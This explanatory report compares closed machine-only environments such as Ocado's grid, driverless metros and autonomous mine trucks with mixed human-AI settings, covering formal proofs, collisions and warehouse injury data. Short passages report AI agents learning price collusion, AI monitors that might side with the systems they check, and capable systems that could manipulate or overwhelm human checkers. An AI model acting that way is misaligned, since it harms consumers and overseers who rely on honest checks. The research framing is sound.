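# Closed all-AI environments and mixed human-AI environments: which is safer for deployment

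## What closed and mixed environments are

In a closed environment, only automated systems interact with one another during normal operation, while in a mixed environment people and automated systems interact directly. Which arrangement is safer is an open question.

At the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, robots fetch groceries on two grids, one for chilled goods and one for goods at room temperature. According to *Hives of activity*, a 2020 article in the Royal Academy of Engineering's magazine *Ingenia*, each grid is the size of three football pitches and holds over 1,700 identical robots. They run on rails above stacks of bins and pass one another at 8 metres a second with less than 10 millimetres to spare. A central control system contacts every robot ten times a second and clears it to move to a particular square. Once the robot has left a square, it reports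 the square as free. If a robot stops dead, it doesn't report its square as free, so no other robot is cleared to drive into it.

A city street, by contrast, is a mixed environment. Driverless cars there meet pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, who don't need clearance from a control system to move. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had brought its driverless service to 14 US cities by September 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Since mid-October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa can hail one of its cars, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

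Neither example is quite pure. At the edge of the Erith grid, people at pick stations take items out of the bins and pack the orders. These stations are part of the boundary, the places where people, goods, money or instructions enter or leave a closed environment. On a street with enough robotaxis, some encounters are between two robotaxis. "Closed" therefore describes how a particular space normally runs, not a whole business.

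### Alignment of an agent, safety of an environment

In this report, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. It is aligned to the extent that it does what the people it acts for want, including what they leave unstated. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an instruction to buy new shoes, which carries unstated limits on size, price and delivery time. An agent that bought any pair at any price would follow the instruction without doing what the person wanted.

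Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* defines an accident as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, including death, injury, property damage, pollution and a failed mission. The losses that matter most for comparing the safety of closed and mixed environments are harm to people, loss of property and the spread of instability, for example from one market to another.

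In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that a growing share of losses comes from interactions among components that all work as designed. Software can do what its developers intended and still contribute to a loss, because the intended behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. Leveson's cases are industrial disasters such as the Texas City refinery explosion, so they concern people, machinery and conventional control systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about AI agents, which can clash even if each is faithful to its own user, because the users want different things.

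### Why evidence about one kind of machine may not hold for another

These environments use different kinds of automation. A fixed-rule controller, such as a railway signalling system, follows rules engineers wrote in advance and does not learn. A learning algorithm changes its behaviour in response to feedback. For example, a pricing program may try various prices and gradually favour those that earned the most. A language-model agent uses a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, to make decisions, and usually receives its instructions as ordinary text.

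Much of the track record of closed environments comes from fixed-rule controllers, and there are good reasons not to apply it to newer systems. Engineers can at least inspect a fixed rule before switching the machine on. A learning algorithm's behaviour depends on its experience, which includes the behaviour of any other learners around it. A language-model agent's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and the information it receives, and small changes to any of these can alter it substantially.

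*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which two sellers offer the same product and every buyer goes to the cheaper one. Theory predicts that prices in such a market fall almost to cost. The study tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings, including each algorithm against itself. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended in the competitive price range. Language-model agents that saw the raw price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high when they played against agents of the same kind. Those that received a summary of past results and revised their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price instead. Pricing therefore depended on both the type of agent and how it was deployed, so results from one setup were a poor guide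 to another.

Results can also fail to transfer between language models. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) put seven populations of language-model agents through the same 228 situations under five rules, 33,924 games in all, and measured how many agents survived. Which rules were safe depended on the population. Some findings held throughout, such as that one of the five rules was not clearly the safest in any situation for any population, so transfer should be checked for each result rather than ruled out in advance.

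Model generations also differ. Anthropic had swarms of Claude agents spend 12 hours building a computer game together. In swarms of 80, agents running on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes and left most of them unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. Newer models completed most of theirs. Agents running on two of those newer models did so largely by staying out of one another's files, which avoids conflict but involves little cooperation.

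Research on groups of agents is young. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists "multi-agent stability" as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but notes that practice for multi-agent systems is less mature than for some of the other principles. Its research priorities also include confining agents to controlled environments so that mistakes stay contained.

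### Origin and permeability

An environment in which software agents trade, negotiate or exchange information has a less obvious boundary than a warehouse does. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers the most developed vocabulary for describing that boundary. The paper describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another, along two dimensions.

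Agent economies differ in their origin and their permeability. Somebody may build one on purpose, or it may arise spontaneously as many firms and individuals adopt agents for their own reasons. Permeability is how far events inside the economy affect the outside, and the reverse. The two dimensions are independent. A laboratory might deliberately build a sealed economy for experiments, while a regulator might deliberately build an open one. A spontaneous economy could end up partly sealed because people and agents find it awkward to do business with each other. If an economy is both spontaneous and fully permeable, it is just AI agents taking part in the ordinary human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading there by default.

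They want insulation mainly to prevent contagion. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible, and a failure could reach the human economy before anyone reacts. As a warning, they cite the 2010 flash crash, a very fast and deep fall in share prices in which automated trading played a large part. Insulation also protects people if agents learn to exploit one another. Researchers can study that behaviour in a sealed economy, whereas in a permeable one it is fraud with real victims.

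Agents can be partly insulated from the human economy without being completely cut off from it. One proposal is to give them their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money, so that rapid trading between agents does not spread directly into human markets. More generally, guardrails can make a permeable economy relatively impermeable. How much insulation a sector needs may depend on its risks. For example, only agents intended for high-risk work might have to pass trials in a sealed environment first.

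But the same researchers concede that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless." An agent market is valuable because of its effects on the real world, and every channel that carries those effects can also let harm out. A follow-up paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, calls this the leakage problem. The paper recommends that operators define the channels in advance, monitor them and control what passes through, with people verifying important outputs before they take effect. It also acknowledges that a sufficiently capable system could manipulate the people doing the checking or overwhelm them with requests.

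The other difficulty is that no single actor controls permeability. It results from the choices of everyone who connects an agent to a bank account, a shop or a client, and reducing it requires many parties to act together even though each may gain from staying connected. Ocado owns its warehouse grid and can decide who and what may enter, but nobody has that control over an economy of agents that arose spontaneously. Using a physical closed environment as a model therefore makes a digital one look somewhat easier to control than it is.

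All of this is a conceptual framework, and nobody has yet shown by experiment how much protection a given degree of insulation buys.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Interactions among AI agents can cause failures in both closed and mixed environments. Hammond and colleagues classify these failures by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation among them is desirable.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to fit their actions together. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe, provided that everyone picks the same side. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, now a very old language model, on different conventions for making way for an emergency vehicle. One learned the American practice of pulling over to the right, and the other learned an Indian convention of yielding to the left. The models failed to clear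 a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. Each model followed the convention it had learned, and the failures didn't depend on any pedestrian or human driver misbehaving.

Conflict arises when agents with different but not wholly opposed goals end up with one outcome when another would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. For example, an AI assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This suits the user but causes a mess if everyone's assistant does it. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents shared a resource such as a fishing lake or a common pasture. The best of the 15 models tested avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of runs.

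Collusion is the reverse problem, in which agents cooperate in a way that harms others. The standard example is sellers acting together to keep prices high, which software can learn to do without any developer intending it. Collusion also threatens safety measures in which one AI system checks another, because the checker could side with the system it checks.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because they come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents are better at achieving their goals.

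Ownership also matters. At Erith, one company sets the same goal and convention for every robot, which leaves little room for conflict or miscoordination. No single company sets these in a market where thousands of owners deploy agents, even if no humans trade in it.

### The two rival claims

The case for separation is that it removes people, the hardest part of the problem. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups that contain both people and machines, describes machine behaviour as generally predictable and persistent, whereas people make errors, adapt and give way to peer pressure. People also cooperate less with machines than with each other and exploit them more, so a designer cannot rely only on studies of how people treat each other. In one cooperative game that the review covers, groups that combined people with bots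 trained on human behaviour did worse than both all-human and all-bot groups. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and colleagues) suggests that a main practical challenge in hybrid markets may lie more in dealings between agents and humans than in dealings between agents. Hammond and colleagues, who are otherwise worried about groups of agents, say that highly controlled settings such as automated warehouses do not suffer from the most severe risks.

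The Erith warehouse is weaker evidence than it looks, because its grid has a single controller as well as no people. Paul Clarke, then Ocado's chief technology officer, told Ingenia that robots moving around the grid and dodging one another on their own could not have achieved the required throughput. Central control may therefore explain the warehouse's orderliness better than the absence of people does. Tsvetkova and colleagues also report experiments in which mixing helped. Human groups solved coordination problems faster when bots that behaved slightly at random were placed at central points in the network.

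The case against separation is that it removes the people who would notice and stop a failure between machines. Anthropic expects some institutions to become human-AI hybrids and others to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper. Existing institutions, however, rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. Agents that share a model and a situation also tend to act alike, so a mistake that would have stayed isolated among varied people can occur everywhere at once, with nobody present who is inclined to act differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that even simple artificial agents can produce unintended outcomes when they are numerous and depend on one another.

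This argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that people, if present, would see the failure and have time to act. At the speeds Tomašev and colleagues have in mind, they often would not. Leveson also observes that operators who supervise automation make mistakes because they are confused about what state the system is in. A person nominally in charge of a process too fast to follow may do very little to make it safer.

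Both claims can be true of the same system, since one is about how often failures start and the other is about how far they spread before something stops them. A closed environment could have fewer failures than a mixed one and still be more dangerous, if its failures grow larger before they reach anyone who can intervene.

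## How closed physical systems are made safe, and when their assumptions fail

Railways had a way to prevent collisions long before software agents existed. A train may enter a stretch of track only once the signalling system has established that the stretch is empty, and the train must be able to stop before the stretch ends. Driverless metros and warehouse grids still work this way. Most of the machines in these systems are fixed-rule controllers.

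### Interlocking, train protection and platform doors

The interlocking is the part of a signalling system that stops two trains from being on the same section of track at once. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, describe how the interlocking turns readings from sensors along the line into Boolean equations, formulas whose terms are either true or false. In simplified form, a train may take a route if every section on it is empty, the points (the movable rails at junctions) are set for that route, and no other train holds a route that crosses it. If any of these conditions is false, the signal stays red.

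Automatic train protection physically stops a train, which a red signal does not, by triggering the emergency brake when the train goes too fast. The on-board software works out where the train is and computes a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point that still lets the train stop in time. The curve depends on the shape of the track, especially its slopes.

Modern metros link trains to trackside computers by radio. *Automation in urban public transportation* (Brodeo, 2016) describes how this works. Each train transmits its position to a trackside computer responsible for one zone of the line. The trackside computer exchanges information with the interlocking and sends the train a point it may not pass. The onboard computer converts this limit into a speed profile and enforces it.

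Train protection is separate from whatever drives the train, so it catches mistakes by both human drivers and driving software. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025), a study of automating Europe's mainline trains, relies on this independence because a separate barrier allows the driving software to meet a less demanding standard. The design gave the driving module the lowest and cheapest safety level, but the study could not confirm that this was enough. It also had to re-examine the existing barriers, because engineers had designed them for trains with human drivers.

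Rail engineers grade automation by which tasks people still do. The table combines the versions of these grades in UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2018) and the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). UITP is the international association of public transport operators and authorities, and the Office of Rail and Road is Britain's rail regulator.

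| Grade | Starting and stopping | Watching for people and obstacles | Closing the doors | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Attendant or system | Attendant |
| 4 | System | System | System | System, control-room staff or both |

Grade 4 trains run unattended, with no staff needed on board. Under the British rules for Grade 4, a train stays where it is by default. A train at a platform must be incapable of moving until the system has positive confirmation that no emergency alarm is active, every door is closed and secured, and nothing is caught between the train and the platform or lying on the track ahead. If a train stopped between stations cannot confirm within a set time that it is safe to move, the operator must treat it as failed and recover it.

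People also stay involved when anything unusual happens. When obstacle detection stops a train, only an authorised person may restart it, after recording the suspected cause and how it was resolved. Human drivers also do things that aren't on any list of driving tasks, such as noticing a damaged rail or severe weather, and the regulator asks operators to work out how these will be done without a driver.

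Passengers could most easily get into the closed space at the platform edge. Most automated lines put a wall there, with doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them. According to UITP, 77% of stations on automated lines had platform doors at the end of 2018, as did 87% of those built in the previous decade. The alternative is to detect intruders and stop the trains. Nuremberg's two driverless lines do this with cameras and radar, according to the research organisation Fraunhofer. Doors have the advantage of preventing intrusions, and they don't raise false alarms.

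### How far apart trains must be

The safe distance between two trains has three parts. Suppose a train is travelling at speed *v* and there is a delay of *t* seconds before its brakes act. It covers a distance of *vt* in that time. It then slows at a constant rate *a*, which takes *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed while slowing is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/2*a* before it stops. Adding a margin *m* for errors in measuring position gives

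*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *m*.

For a train at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a 1-second delay and braking at 1 m/s², the reaction distance is 20 metres and the braking distance is 400/2 = 200 metres. The train therefore needs 220 metres plus the margin.

This formula treats the tail of the train in front as a fixed wall because a train that derails or hits something can stop much more abruptly than its brakes would allow, and the train behind must still have room to stop. This leaves more space than is needed when the train in front brakes normally, since that train also travels some distance before stopping.

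Stopping distance is more sensitive to changes in speed and braking rate than to a short extra delay. Another second of delay adds 20 metres. Doubling the speed to 40 m/s raises the total from 220 to 840 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Halving the braking rate, as slippery rails might, adds 200 metres. A 3% downhill slope reduces the braking rate by about 0.3 m/s², which lengthens the braking distance from 200 to roughly 285 metres.

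A railway can measure its trains' speed and test its radio delays. The braking rate is harder to predict because it depends partly on the state of the rails that day. If a train brakes less strongly than the worst case allowed for in the calculation, the calculated safe distance may be too short.

### Proving that a closed system is safe

For a closed system, a proof can cover every case, not just the ones somebody thought to test. Engineers choose a property that must always hold, such as "no section of track contains two trains". They show that it holds when the system starts, and that if it holds at any moment, it still holds after any single action the rules permit. Therefore no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can break it.

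Listing every action is the hard part, and it is easier in a closed system. A metro line has only a few types of agent, mainly trains, points and doors. One owner controls them all, so no train runs somebody else's software. A fixed protocol defines which messages exist and what each one means. Everything else, including the brakes, the weather and the ways a sensor can break, goes into a list of assumptions about the surroundings. A street can't meet these conditions, because cyclists follow no protocol that a prover could write down. Any assumption about their behavior cautious enough to guarantee safety would prevent cars from moving at all.

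Paris metro line 14, which opened as a driverless line in October 1998, is the standard example of such a proof. Its operator, RATP, had the safety-critical software written with the B method. Engineers using this method begin with a mathematical specification of what the program must achieve. They refine it in steps until it is detailed enough to translate into ordinary code, and at each step they prove that the new version satisfies the previous one. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presented the project as a successful large-scale use of the method.

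The line 14 software came to over 110,000 lines of B, which translated into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. Lecomte and colleagues also report that, for a typical on-board train-protection program, a tool generated 23,000 proof obligations, which are statements that must be true for the refinement steps to be valid. The tool proved 83% of them automatically, and engineers had to help prove the remaining nearly 4,000.

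Lecomte and colleagues, writing more than twenty years after line 14 opened, report that nobody found a bug in its software during validation, on-site testing or operation once the proof was complete. They work for ClearSy, which supplies the tool used for the proofs, and some bugs may have gone undetected. Still, the industry has adopted the method repeatedly. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) notes that Siemens has adapted the line 14 product for many other metros, including Paris line 4, and that around 100 lines use an Alstom product built with B. The European standard for railway software recommends formal methods for the most critical functions (*Software is infrastructure*, 2025).

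The proof covered only sequential code that cannot be interrupted, according to RATP slides published on the tool's own site (Atelier B, 2001). It did not cover real-time behaviour or the underlying base software. The hardware that runs the code can also fail, and the specification can be wrong. Lecomte and colleagues, who have good reason to promote formal methods, say that using one is not enough to demonstrate safety.

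Wrong data can also make a system unsafe. Even a correct program will make dangerous decisions if its map puts a signal in the wrong place. Railways used to check this data by hand, which typically meant comparing 100,000 constantly changing items against 1,000 rules and took more than six months. Automated checking takes minutes, not counting the time needed to write the rules in mathematical form.

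In 2012, engineers formalised the safety argument for the whole signalling system on New York's subway line 7. Their models included the properties that the argument needed from each computer and operating procedure. Proof can do little more about assumptions than show exactly which ones the conclusion depends on, so somebody still has to check that they are true.

### Reserving squares in a warehouse

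A warehouse grid has squares instead of sections of track, and its planner has to route thousands of robots. The planner usually reserves squares for particular times, using a table with an entry for every square at every short time step. For each robot, it searches for a path through the free entries, counting waiting on a square as a move. It then marks those entries as taken and plans the next robot's path around them.

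Two rules keep the robots apart. No two robots may occupy the same square at the same step, and no two neighbours may swap squares between one step and the next, since they would meet halfway. If *p*ᵢ(*t*) is the square that robot *i* occupies at step *t*, then for any two robots *i* and *j* the plan must satisfy

*p*ᵢ(*t*) ≠ *p*ⱼ(*t*), and never both *p*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *p*ⱼ(*t*) and *p*ⱼ(*t*+1) = *p*ᵢ(*t*).

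Suppose one robot has reserved a crossing at step 7 and another would reach it at the same step. The second robot can wait one step or take a different route. A real robot overlaps two squares while it moves between them, so the planner has to reserve both until the move is complete.

Planning robots one at a time is fast, but the last robots planned can end up with long detours or no route. A busy grid therefore needs constant replanning. Ocado Group says its software continually updates the fleet's plan as new orders arrive, with each robot taking up a single square. Ingenia says the controller can make three million routing calculations a second and that the system scheduling the robots is based on machine learning, which makes Ocado's planner a partial exception among the systems here. CNN (2021) quotes Alex Harvey, then the company's chief of advanced technology, saying that the robots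 "go on a collision course only to divert at the last moment". This is safe as long as the turn is already in the plan, but it would be reckless if each robot decided for itself when to turn.

A plan of this kind assumes that every robot is in the right place at the right time. Ocado's clearance rule handles robots that are late or stuck, but it assumes that a robot has really left a square when it reports leaving, and that a robot without clearance can stop. Ocado Group's *Our technology* gives a top speed of 4 metres a second and a rate of ten messages a second to each robot, so a robot can travel 40 centimetres between messages.

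Ocado tests new control software on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the warehouse, before using it on the real grid. This is much cheaper than crashing real robots, but it doesn't prove the software is safe, and simulated robots fail only in the ways their programmers have included.

### The safety record of driverless metros

UITP's *The Benefits of Full Metro Automation* (2019) credits fully automated metros with "no fatalities in over 35 years". This is the most useful figure, but it comes from an association of the organisations that run the lines. The brief draws on the experience of operators of automated networks and aims to encourage more cities to automate.

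It also doesn't define which deaths count. The same document says that barriers and intrusion detection mean suicides "are minimised", which suggests there have been some. The zero is probably a count of passengers killed by a failure of the automated system, or something similar. The figure also predates much of today's network. Automated lines grew from 1,026 km at the end of 2018 to over 1,350 km two years later, by UITP's count. Riyadh has since added 176 km, and its automated lines carried more than 200 million passengers between December 2024 and March 2026, according to Railway Pro's *Study*.

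Brodeo's slides on RATP's achievements likewise report no accidents on automated lines in Paris as of 2016. They give error rates of one per thousand hours for a human operator, one per ten thousand hours for a well-trained operator, and less than one per billion hours for an automated system. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Nobody has measured that rate by observing Paris metro trains, so it must come largely from engineering analysis and is best read as a design figure.

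Even if the record is as good as the operators say, it is hard to know how much of it comes from removing the driver. Driverless metros run on their own tracks, most of their stations have platform doors, and many of the lines are fairly new. UITP concedes that conventional lines with automatic train operation also avoid speeding and running through red signals. A fair comparison would be with a metro that has a driver and the same doors and train protection, but UITP's brief doesn't include one. The record does support the narrower claim that fixed-rule controllers on a well-guarded track can carry enormous numbers of people with very few serious accidents.

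### Three collisions between machines

Collisions happen inside closed spaces. Nobody was hurt in the three described here, which counts in favour of keeping people out, but each happened because the machines did not behave as the designers had assumed.

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on Ocado's grid at Erith and started a fire. Ten months earlier, Ingenia had explained how clearance prevents collisions even when a robot breaks down. The Grocer reported that around 800 staff had left the building by the time fire crews arrived, and that 100 firefighters attended with 15 engines. Ocado cancelled thousands of orders or moved them to other sites. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) put the damage at less than 1% of the grid.

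The company said the collision caused the fire but did not explain why the robots collided. If the planner reserved the same square for two robots, the central logic was wrong. If a robot slid past its square or misreported its position, the planner may have worked correctly with false information. The clearance rule protects against a robot that stops unexpectedly, but not against one that fails to stop.

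An earlier fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover shows how much depends on what happens after the first failure. In 2019 an electrical fault in a battery set a single robot alight. The fire spread through the building and removed about 10% of the company's capacity, and the site had still not reopened two years later. Ocado says that many of the measures that contained the Erith fire followed a safety review in 2019. The comparison is weak because the fires had different causes, but one faulty robot at Andover did far more damage than three colliding robots did at Erith. The proofs and plans above deal only with preventing collisions, not with containing their effects.

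In 2019, two trucks collided at Jimblebar, an iron ore mine in Western Australia where BHP had moved to an all-autonomous truck fleet in November 2017. An unloaded truck lost traction on a road wet from rain and slid into the path of a loaded one. BHP called it "a traction event caused by a fast-moving weather system". The trucks were travelling at 14 and 27 km/h, and no workers were nearby.

A wet road reduces *a*, the braking rate in the stopping-distance formula, and the trucks' instructions did not change to compensate. Because braking distance depends on *v*²/*a*, a truck that has lost three quarters of its grip must halve its speed to stop in the same distance. BHP told the state regulator that it had not applied speed restrictions because the weather came on so suddenly, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. The regulator ordered the mine to put adequate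 controls in place. Mining Technology pointed out that the regulator's own code of practice gave no guidance on heavy rain beyond a general statement about suspending operations in bad weather.

The regulator's director of mine safety, Andrew Chaplyn, stressed that operators run these trucks from control rooms, some in distant Perth, and that somebody must check local conditions. A driver who feels a truck begin to slide slows down, but at Jimblebar that information had to reach the fleet another way, and it didn't arrive in time.

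The cause of the third collision is disputed. On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, also in Western Australia, reversed slowly into another that was parked. AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG* reports that the back corner of the moving truck hit the other's cab. Press reports, including *Not so autonomous*, linked the accident to a dropout in the wireless network that connects the trucks to their control centre. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said that it "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system" and that the company's driverless trucks had safely travelled over 24.7 million kilometres.

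Both accounts could be true if "the autonomous system" means the trucks and their software but not the network. That definition is too narrow for safety purposes, because a truck that relies on radio messages to know where other trucks are is only as safe as its response to losing those messages. The dropout also doesn't fully explain what happened. Driverless haul trucks can be set to stop when they lose contact, and WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes two that did so before a near miss with staff. If the trucks at Christmas Creek had the same protection, a lost connection should have halted the one that was reversing. Fortescue promised a full investigation and said it would share the details with the industry and regulators. The figure of 24.7 million kilometres means little without a count of the minor collisions over that distance.

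### What language-model agents lack

A safety proof needs a complete statement of what counts as going wrong. For a metro, the statement is that no two trains may be on the same section of track. Nobody has such a statement for open-ended tasks described in ordinary language. If a user sends an agent to buy shoes and lists every limit that comes to mind, the agent could still choose a pair that any friend would have known to avoid.

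Researchers are still deciding what a specification for an agent would contain. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes three ingredients: a formal model of how agents compute, a logic for stating properties of that model, and a set of basic terms for the domain, such as "payment" or "file deleted". The choice of terms limits what a proof can cover. If the model records only that an agent sent an email, nothing proved about the agent can depend on whether the email was helpful or fraudulent.

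*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) raises a further, theoretical objection. It argues that an agent's safety cannot be decided or certified after the fact, because a language model connected to an external memory can in principle carry out any computation. This is related to other results in computing that rule out a general procedure for deciding how arbitrary programs will behave. Railways never needed such a procedure, because RATP's suppliers built one specific program together with its proof. The objection rules out a universal checker for finished agents, but it leaves open whether developers could build a more restricted agent whose safety they can prove, by giving up some of the flexibility that makes people want agents.

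Much of the recent work puts a provable structure around the language model instead of specifying the model itself. AgentVerify, described in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), treats the model as an unpredictable oracle inside a finite-state machine, a fixed list of states and permitted moves between them. A checker can then explore the moves that any output might trigger and confirm that none leads to a forbidden state. Automatic train protection similarly works without knowing what the driver will do. This approach works best when the danger shows up as a forbidden move, as when a train goes too fast. It works less well for bad advice, which a state machine may be unable to distinguish from good advice.

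The surrounding software must also match the model that the checker examined. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines 30 properties that a multi-agent system should satisfy, such as freedom from deadlock, where agents wait for one another forever. It leaves automatically deriving formal models from real code to future work. On line 14, the code was translated from the proved specification, so the two were less likely to differ.

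Some researchers settle for probabilities instead of certainty. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes a logic that can express statements such as "the agent satisfies this rule with probability at least 0.99". This is a realistic way to describe language models, but 0.99 is far below railway standards. An agent that keeps a rule 99% of the time on each task has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 independent tasks without breaking it. The probability is also usually estimated from tests, and a new model or prompt can change it.

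*TraceFix* (Xia, Ehsan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more direct tests of how much a verified protocol helps language-model agents in practice. In this system, an agent writes a protocol for coordinating several others. A model checker then searches the protocol for sequences of events that end badly, and the agent repairs it until the checker finds none. The other agents receive their parts of the protocol as prompts, while a monitor blocks any coordination step that the protocol's structure does not allow. Verified protocols cut the rate at which agents got stuck to 14.1%, from 31.1% with unverified protocols under the same conditions.

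That is a large improvement, but the remaining failure rate would still be high enough to close a metro line. Some trials deliberately injected faults, so the figure is not a forecast for normal use. But the protocols had already passed the checker, so the remaining failures probably arose where the real agents departed from the protocols' assumptions, for instance by never sending a message that another agent was waiting for. A monitor can block a forbidden action much more easily than it can make a model perform a required one.

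Checking each action as it happens is more practical. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks the messages between negotiating agents against fixed rules. This method gives up complete proof so that it can run fast enough for a live system. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), goes further by constraining the model's output during generation, so that an agent cannot, for example, issue a refund before checking the customer's identity. It achieved 100% conformance with the specified rules across several benchmarks.

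That result shows that language-model agents can be held to hard limits when somebody has written the limits down. Agent-C can also use a language model to draft the rules from a company's ordinary written policy, which saves work, but somebody still has to check that the formal rules match what the policy meant. With tools like these, a shop could guarantee that its purchasing agent never spends over £100 without approval, but not that the agent buys the right shoes.

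## Accidents and injuries where people meet a closed system

No closed physical environment stays closed all the time, because people supply it, repair it, and take over when it stops. GeekWire, a technology news site, toured an Amazon warehouse near Austin, Texas, that has 3,000 employees. Wheeled robots called Hercules drives carry shelving units around a fenced floor. Workers at fixed stations take items from the shelves when the shelves arrive, and technicians go behind the fence when a robot needs attention.

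When two robots collide on a floor closed to people, they usually damage only each other. People get hurt at the edge of the closed space, in areas they share with the machines, and when a system switches between automatic and manual operation. Most of the machines in the cases below are fixed-rule controllers, and none is a language-model agent.

### Faster work at the picking station

Warehouse robots take over the walking and much of the heavy lifting. A manager at the Austin site told GeekWire that he used to walk 20 miles a night as a picker, collecting items for orders. In a robotic warehouse, robots bring shelves to the picker, who stands in one spot and repeats the same few movements all shift.

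Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots, using yearly records from 141 warehouses between 2016 and 2020. With robots, the rate of severe injuries, which make a worker miss days of work, was 40% lower, but the rate of non-severe injuries was 77% higher. According to *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, a summary from Greenwood's university, George Mason, severe injuries include broken bones and bad falls, while non-severe ones include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often put a worker on light duties.

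The proposed cause is that the work left to people becomes faster and more repetitive. The researchers tested this using Amazon's busiest periods, such as Prime Day and Black Friday. If pace is the cause, sprains and strains should rise more than cuts and fractures in those periods, and the gap should be larger in robotic warehouses than in traditional ones. They found this pattern, which counts against some other explanations, such as inexperienced seasonal staff, who would probably have more cuts and bruises too. But Amazon chose which warehouses to automate, so robotic sites may differ in other ways, and the researchers attribute the rise only partly to pace.

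Workers' accounts fit these results. In online posts the researchers analysed, people at robotic sites described the job as "not physically exhausting". Some also reported targets two to three times as high as at traditional sites, and work so repetitive that they burned out or "zoned out".

Reveal's *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020) seems to contradict the finding on severe injuries. Reveal, an investigative news organisation, obtained weekly injury figures for more than 150 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2019. Among warehouses shipping small and medium-sized items, the most common type, those with robots had over 50% more serious injuries per worker. OnLabor cites a union coalition, the Strategic Organizing Center, whose figures put the 2019 serious injury rate 54% higher at robotic sites than at other sites. However, Amazon's figures for 2022,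 published by GeekWire, show that robotic sites had a 15% lower rate of recordable incidents and an 18% lower rate of incidents that caused lost working time.

Different definitions of a serious injury could explain much of the conflict between Reveal and the academic study. Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or job restrictions, whereas Burtch and colleagues counted it as non-severe if the worker moved to light duties without missing a day. Reveal's category therefore combines injuries that were rarer at robotic sites with injuries that were more common there.

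Suppose traditional warehouses had 100 injuries that Reveal would call serious, of which 25 led to days off and 75 only to job restrictions. Applying the study's percentages to robotic warehouses with the same number of workers gives 15 injuries with days off and about 133 with only restrictions, a total increase of 48%, which is close to Reveal's result. If the split were 50–50, the total would rise by less than 19%, and if two thirds of the injuries led to days off, it would hardly change. These splits are invented, and the calculation assumes that injuries leading to restrictions rose as fast as non-severe injuries in general. Still, the two analyses could be describing the same injuries.

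Amazon's figures are harder to reconcile with the study. In the United States, a recordable injury is roughly one that needs more than first aid, so the recordable rate includes both severe and non-severe injuries. For the study's percentages to produce a 15% fall in the recordable rate, almost four fifths of injuries at traditional sites would have to involve missed work. The figures more likely differ because they cover different periods. Amazon's comparison is for 2022, after the other datasets end, and Amazon describes changes meant to reduce bending and reaching, such as software that shifts work to between mid-thigh and mid-chest height.

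The comparison may also be misleading. Amazon didn't give GeekWire the number of warehouses in each group or publish the same comparison for earlier years. If its sites without robots handle bulkier goods, they could have more injuries for that reason alone. Reveal reduced this problem by comparing warehouses of the same type.

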